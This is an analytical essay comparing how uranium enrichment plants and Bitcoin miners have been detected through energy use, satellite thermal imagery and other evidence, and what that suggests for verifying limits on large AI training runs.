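Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier U-238. Enrichment separates the uranium into a product with a higher share of U-235 and a remainder, called tails, with a lower share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent U-235, and weapons need about 90 percent.

The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting this takes, whatever machine does it. In that respect it resembles a count of FLOP. For *P* kilograms of product, *W* of tails and *F* of feed:

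SWU = *P* × V(product) + *W* × V(tails) − *F* × V(feed)

V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*))

Here *x* is the share of U-235, and V rises as the material gets purer in either isotope. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* calculates that one kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 percent for reactor fuel takes 7.9 SWU if the tails contain 0.25 percent U-235. Reducing the tails to 0.20 percent raises the work to 8.9 SWU but lowers the natural uranium needed from 10.4 kilograms to 9.4.

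*Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) gives a figure of about 208 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram of weapon-grade uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms as enough for a weapon, which comes to 5,200 SWU. A plant that does 5,000 SWU a year therefore makes roughly one weapon's worth annually.

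Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more often. Each pass separates very little, so a plant repeats it through hundreds or thousands of stages and recompresses the gas at each one. A centrifuge spins the gas in a vacuum tube at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions per minute, which pushes the heavier molecules outwards. The table shows the electricity each process needs for 5,000 SWU, spread evenly over a year.

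| Process and source | kWh per SWU | Electricity for 5,000 SWU | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, usual range | 2,400–2,500 | 12–12.5 GWh | 1.4 MW |
| Centrifuge, Zhang and von Hippel | 100–300 | 0.5–1.5 GWh | 57–171 kW |
| Modern centrifuge, World Nuclear Association | 50 | 0.25 GWh | 29 kW |

The two centrifuge figures differ by a factor of two to six, probably in part because machines have improved since 2000. Centrifuges use about a tenth as much energy as diffusion on the older figures, and one-fiftieth as much on the newer one.

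*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a comparison by nuclear proliferation researcher R. Scott Kemp that is consistent with either figure. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a small team could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and ran on a single diesel generator.

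### Diffusion plants in thermal images

Large diffusion plants were easy for thermal satellites to detect because they were huge and turned almost all their electricity into heat. The Portsmouth plant in Ohio had three process buildings of 11 to 13 hectares each and typically drew about 1,000 megawatts, or 2.6 kilowatts per square metre of building. Landsat-5, which took most of the early images, had thermal pixels 120 metres wide and could distinguish temperatures 0.5 to 1°C apart. Zhang and von Hippel calculated that a roof would show this temperature difference if it radiated an extra 3 to 6 watts per square metre, one or two thousandths of the power the plant used per square metre.

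Bernstein (2001) measured the effect in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*. He found about 200 archived Landsat images of Portsmouth from 1988 to 1998, of which 50 were usable, and analysed two. The roofs were 11 to 12°C warmer than the average of the surrounding scene on a windy day in February 1991, and 18 to 22°C warmer on a calm day in March 1994.

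Some of that warmth came from the sun, which can add 10 to 15°C to a roof, so an idle building would also look warm. Bernstein had no image of the plant switched off. He calculated instead that the machinery alone would warm the roofs by 5 to 20°C, depending on the weather and the temperature inside.

A partial shutdown was harder to see. By 1994, the operator had turned off about 90 percent of the stages in one of the three buildings, and its roof was 4°C cooler than the hottest roof. The supplier's image processing could explain half of that difference, so Bernstein drew no firm conclusion. He recommended using thermal images to prompt or prepare inspections, and warned that deliberate concealment would make the images even less useful.

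A thermal image from February 1989 did not show China's Lanzhou plant, which Zhang and von Hippel estimate drew 86 megawatts at its final capacity. The plant may have been idle, since China had stopped making highly enriched uranium there in 1987. Or its heat may have been too diluted to register, because the main building was about 600 metres long but only 60 metres wide, half the width of a Landsat-5 pixel. An ordinary photograph with one-metre resolution, taken in February 2000, showed two rows of eight cooling units with no vapour above them, from which Zhang and von Hippel concluded that the plant was not operating.

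Centrifuge plants are much harder for both kinds of satellite to detect. Pakistan's plant at Kahuta had an estimated capacity of 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, enough for two or three weapons. Zhang and von Hippel estimated that its centrifuges would fit into 650 to 1,100 square metres and give off 150 to 460 watts per square metre, compared with about 70 for an American office building. A plant of that size doesn't need cooling towers. Landsat-5 images of two much larger centrifuge plants, at Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, showed no convincing heat signature.

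Sharper sensors have since solved part of the problem. At SatVu's 3.5-metre resolution, a building the size of Kahuta's would fill 50 to 90 pixels instead of a tenth of one. But an observer would still have to show that a slightly warm roof belonged to an enrichment plant rather than a workshop or a supermarket.

### How centrifuge plants came to light

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how centrifuge technology spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In the best-known cases, the first public evidence came from people, shipments or material samples rather than from measuring heat or electricity.

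An exiled opposition group publicly identified Iran's site at Natanz in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors visited it in February 2003. Later that year, dust samples from Natanz and from a workshop in Tehran contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declarations. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later.

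The United States, Britain and France revealed a second Iranian plant, at Fordow, in September 2009. Their intelligence services had followed its construction and identified its purpose before it started enriching. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a visiting American scientist, a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall stood inside the Yongbyon nuclear complex, one of the most photographed sites in the country, where inspectors had worked until April 2009.

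These are the plants that became public, so they can't show how many others escaped notice. Kemp, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, calls detecting a secret centrifuge programme "enormously difficult". Satellites still help, and Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA routinely uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. For hidden data centres, they propose the same mixture of evidence, including remote sensing, whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence.

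### Enrichment compared with a fixed compute limit

A weapon needs the same amount of uranium however efficient the centrifuges are, so the power needed to enrich it falls in proportion to the energy per SWU. Likewise, the power needed for a training run at a fixed FLOP limit falls in proportion to the energy per operation. But the gain in enrichment was much larger than any between two chip generations. At the current rate of improvement in chips, a 50-fold gain takes 12 to 13 years.

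Enrichment became hard to see partly because it became more efficient and partly because plants could be smaller. Portsmouth had a capacity of 8.3 million SWU a year, about 1,700 times the amount needed for one weapon. Even the smallest diffusion plant in Zhang and von Hippel's list of weapons facilities, at Capenhurst in England, made enough enriched uranium for 20 to 30 weapons a year. A diffusion plant sized for one weapon a year would draw 1.4 megawatts, about a sixtieth of Lanzhou's load, and Landsat-5 would almost certainly have missed it. Argentina built a small diffusion plant in secret at Pilcaniyeu and surprised other governments when it announced the project in 1983.

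The same is true of the strictest compute limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. The load from a training run of that size was already too small to stand out on A100s, and later chips only reduce it further. On B200s in BF16, the run takes about 630 megawatt-hours, two and a half times what modern centrifuges need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon.

Uranium enrichment produced less heat per square metre after centrifuges replaced diffusion, but AI sites have come to produce more because each new chip draws more power as well as doing more work. A 10-megawatt AI site covering 2,000 square metres produces 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre, nearly twice as much as the Portsmouth diffusion plant. Better chips therefore shrink the site needed for a given run, but the site still needs concentrated cooling.

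Inspectors of AI sites would also be unable to use dust sampling, one of the IAEA's most useful tools, because training leaves no particles to detect. But they could track AI hardware more easily than centrifuges. States have learned to make centrifuges themselves, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators need. Chip tracking could therefore find violations that power readings miss, at least for chips made after the tracking starts.

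### More efficient miners, more electricity

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. Their machines compute hashes, short numbers derived from the block's data, until one hash falls below a target value. The winner receives new bitcoins and the transaction fees. About every two weeks, the network's software adjusts the target so that the miners together find one block every ten minutes on average, however fast their machines are.

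Mining efficiency is the energy used per terahash (a trillion hashes), which equals a machine's power divided by its speed in terahashes per second. The table shows the manufacturer's ratings for four machines from Bitmain, the largest producer.

| Machine | Introduced | Speed (terahashes per second) | Power | Joules per terahash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antminer S9 | 2016 | 13.5 | 1,323 W | 98 |
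| Antminer S19 Pro | 2020 | 110 | 3,250 W | 30 |
| Antminer S21 | 2023 | 200 | 3,500 W | 17.5 |
| Antminer S21 XP | 2024 | 270 | 3,645 W | 13.5 |

Energy per hash fell by a factor of 7.3 in eight years, or a factor of 1.28 a year, slightly slower than for AI chips. Power per machine rose 2.8-fold over the same period, and it has also risen for AI hardware.

The network's total speed grew far more, from about 1.5 million terahashes per second in mid-2016 to about 600 million in mid-2024. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university group that tracks mining, estimated that machines in use in 2024 averaged about 28 joules per terahash and used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 16 gigawatts. Even if the average machine in 2016 had used 500 joules per terahash, five times as much as a new S9, the network would have drawn only 0.75 gigawatts.

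More efficient machines did not reduce total electricity use because a miner's income depends on its share of all the hashes. If every miner switched to machines that were twice as efficient and used the same amount of electricity, the network would compute twice as many hashes, the target would become twice as hard to meet, and everyone would earn the same as before. If one miner kept its old machines while the others switched, its share would halve. How much miners can afford to spend in total depends mostly on the price of bitcoin, which rose about 100-fold between mid-2016 and mid-2024.

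Frontier AI developers face similar pressure, since a company that stops expanding falls behind its competitors. But AI training has no equivalent of Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment, which automatically cancels out efficiency gains. A developer that doubles its compute gets a better model even if everyone else does the same. Mining therefore shows that power demand can grow quickly while energy per operation falls, but we can't use it to predict how fast frontier training will grow.

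### China's mining ban

China offers the closest precedent for a government using electricity data against prohibited computing. Its central government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, and the provinces carried it out. On 18 June, Sichuan ordered power companies to search for mining customers, cut off their supply and report back within a week. The order listed 26 suspected sites. Later that year, the national planning agency threatened to raise electricity prices for institutions that mined with subsidised power.

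The Cambridge group estimated that China's share of the network's speed fell from 44 percent in May 2021 to zero in July, after the ban. Its estimate was back up to 22 percent for September and was 21 percent for January 2022, when only the United States had a larger share.

Miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the network in two months, so much of the mining had probably never stopped. The estimates rely on location data from mining pools, through which miners share their income. The pools that supplied data covered less than half of the network, and miners in China now had a reason to hide their location. Estimates of China's share from late 2025 are lower, at about 14 percent according to the data service Hashrate Index and 15 to 20 percent according to the analytics company CryptoQuant.

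A 21 percent share of Bitcoin mining in early 2022 would have meant roughly 2.3 gigawatts of prohibited load in China, or about 700,000 machines like the S19 Pro. The Chinese state controls the grid companies and could read their records without anyone's permission, which a foreign verifier could not do. Continued mining still doesn't prove that the miners couldn't be found in those records. Some local authorities had surplus electricity to sell and little reason to look closely, so mining may have persisted as much because of weak enforcement as weak detection.

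### Small miners and large training sites

Counting miners is difficult even when they aren't trying to hide. The US Energy Information Administration compiled its list of the 137 American mining sites mentioned earlier from scattered sources. In early 2024, it ordered mining companies to report their electricity use, but withdrew the survey within weeks after the industry sued. At full load, the listed sites would draw 10,275 megawatts, or 90 terawatt-hours a year, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that single sites reached 500 megawatts.

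A list of this kind over-represents large sites, but mining also works at small ones. Every hash is a separate calculation, so a 3.5-kilowatt machine in a shed contributes as much as the same machine in a 500-megawatt facility, and it needs only a slow internet connection. Large sites get cheaper electricity and maintenance, but a miner who wants to avoid attention can give up those savings and use small sites.

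A large training run is much harder to split across sites than Bitcoin mining, because its chips have to exchange results at every step. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 12,900 B200s with fast links between them, which favours one site or a few that are closely connected. China's scattered miners are therefore a poor guide to how well a run of that size could stay out of electricity records, though a better one for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs only about 130 B200s, or 17 servers.

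Koopmanschap and Barten expect the difference to narrow as developers learn to train over slower connections, because the same amount of compute could then come from smaller, more widely distributed hardware. Efficient chips would narrow it further by reducing the power needed at each location.
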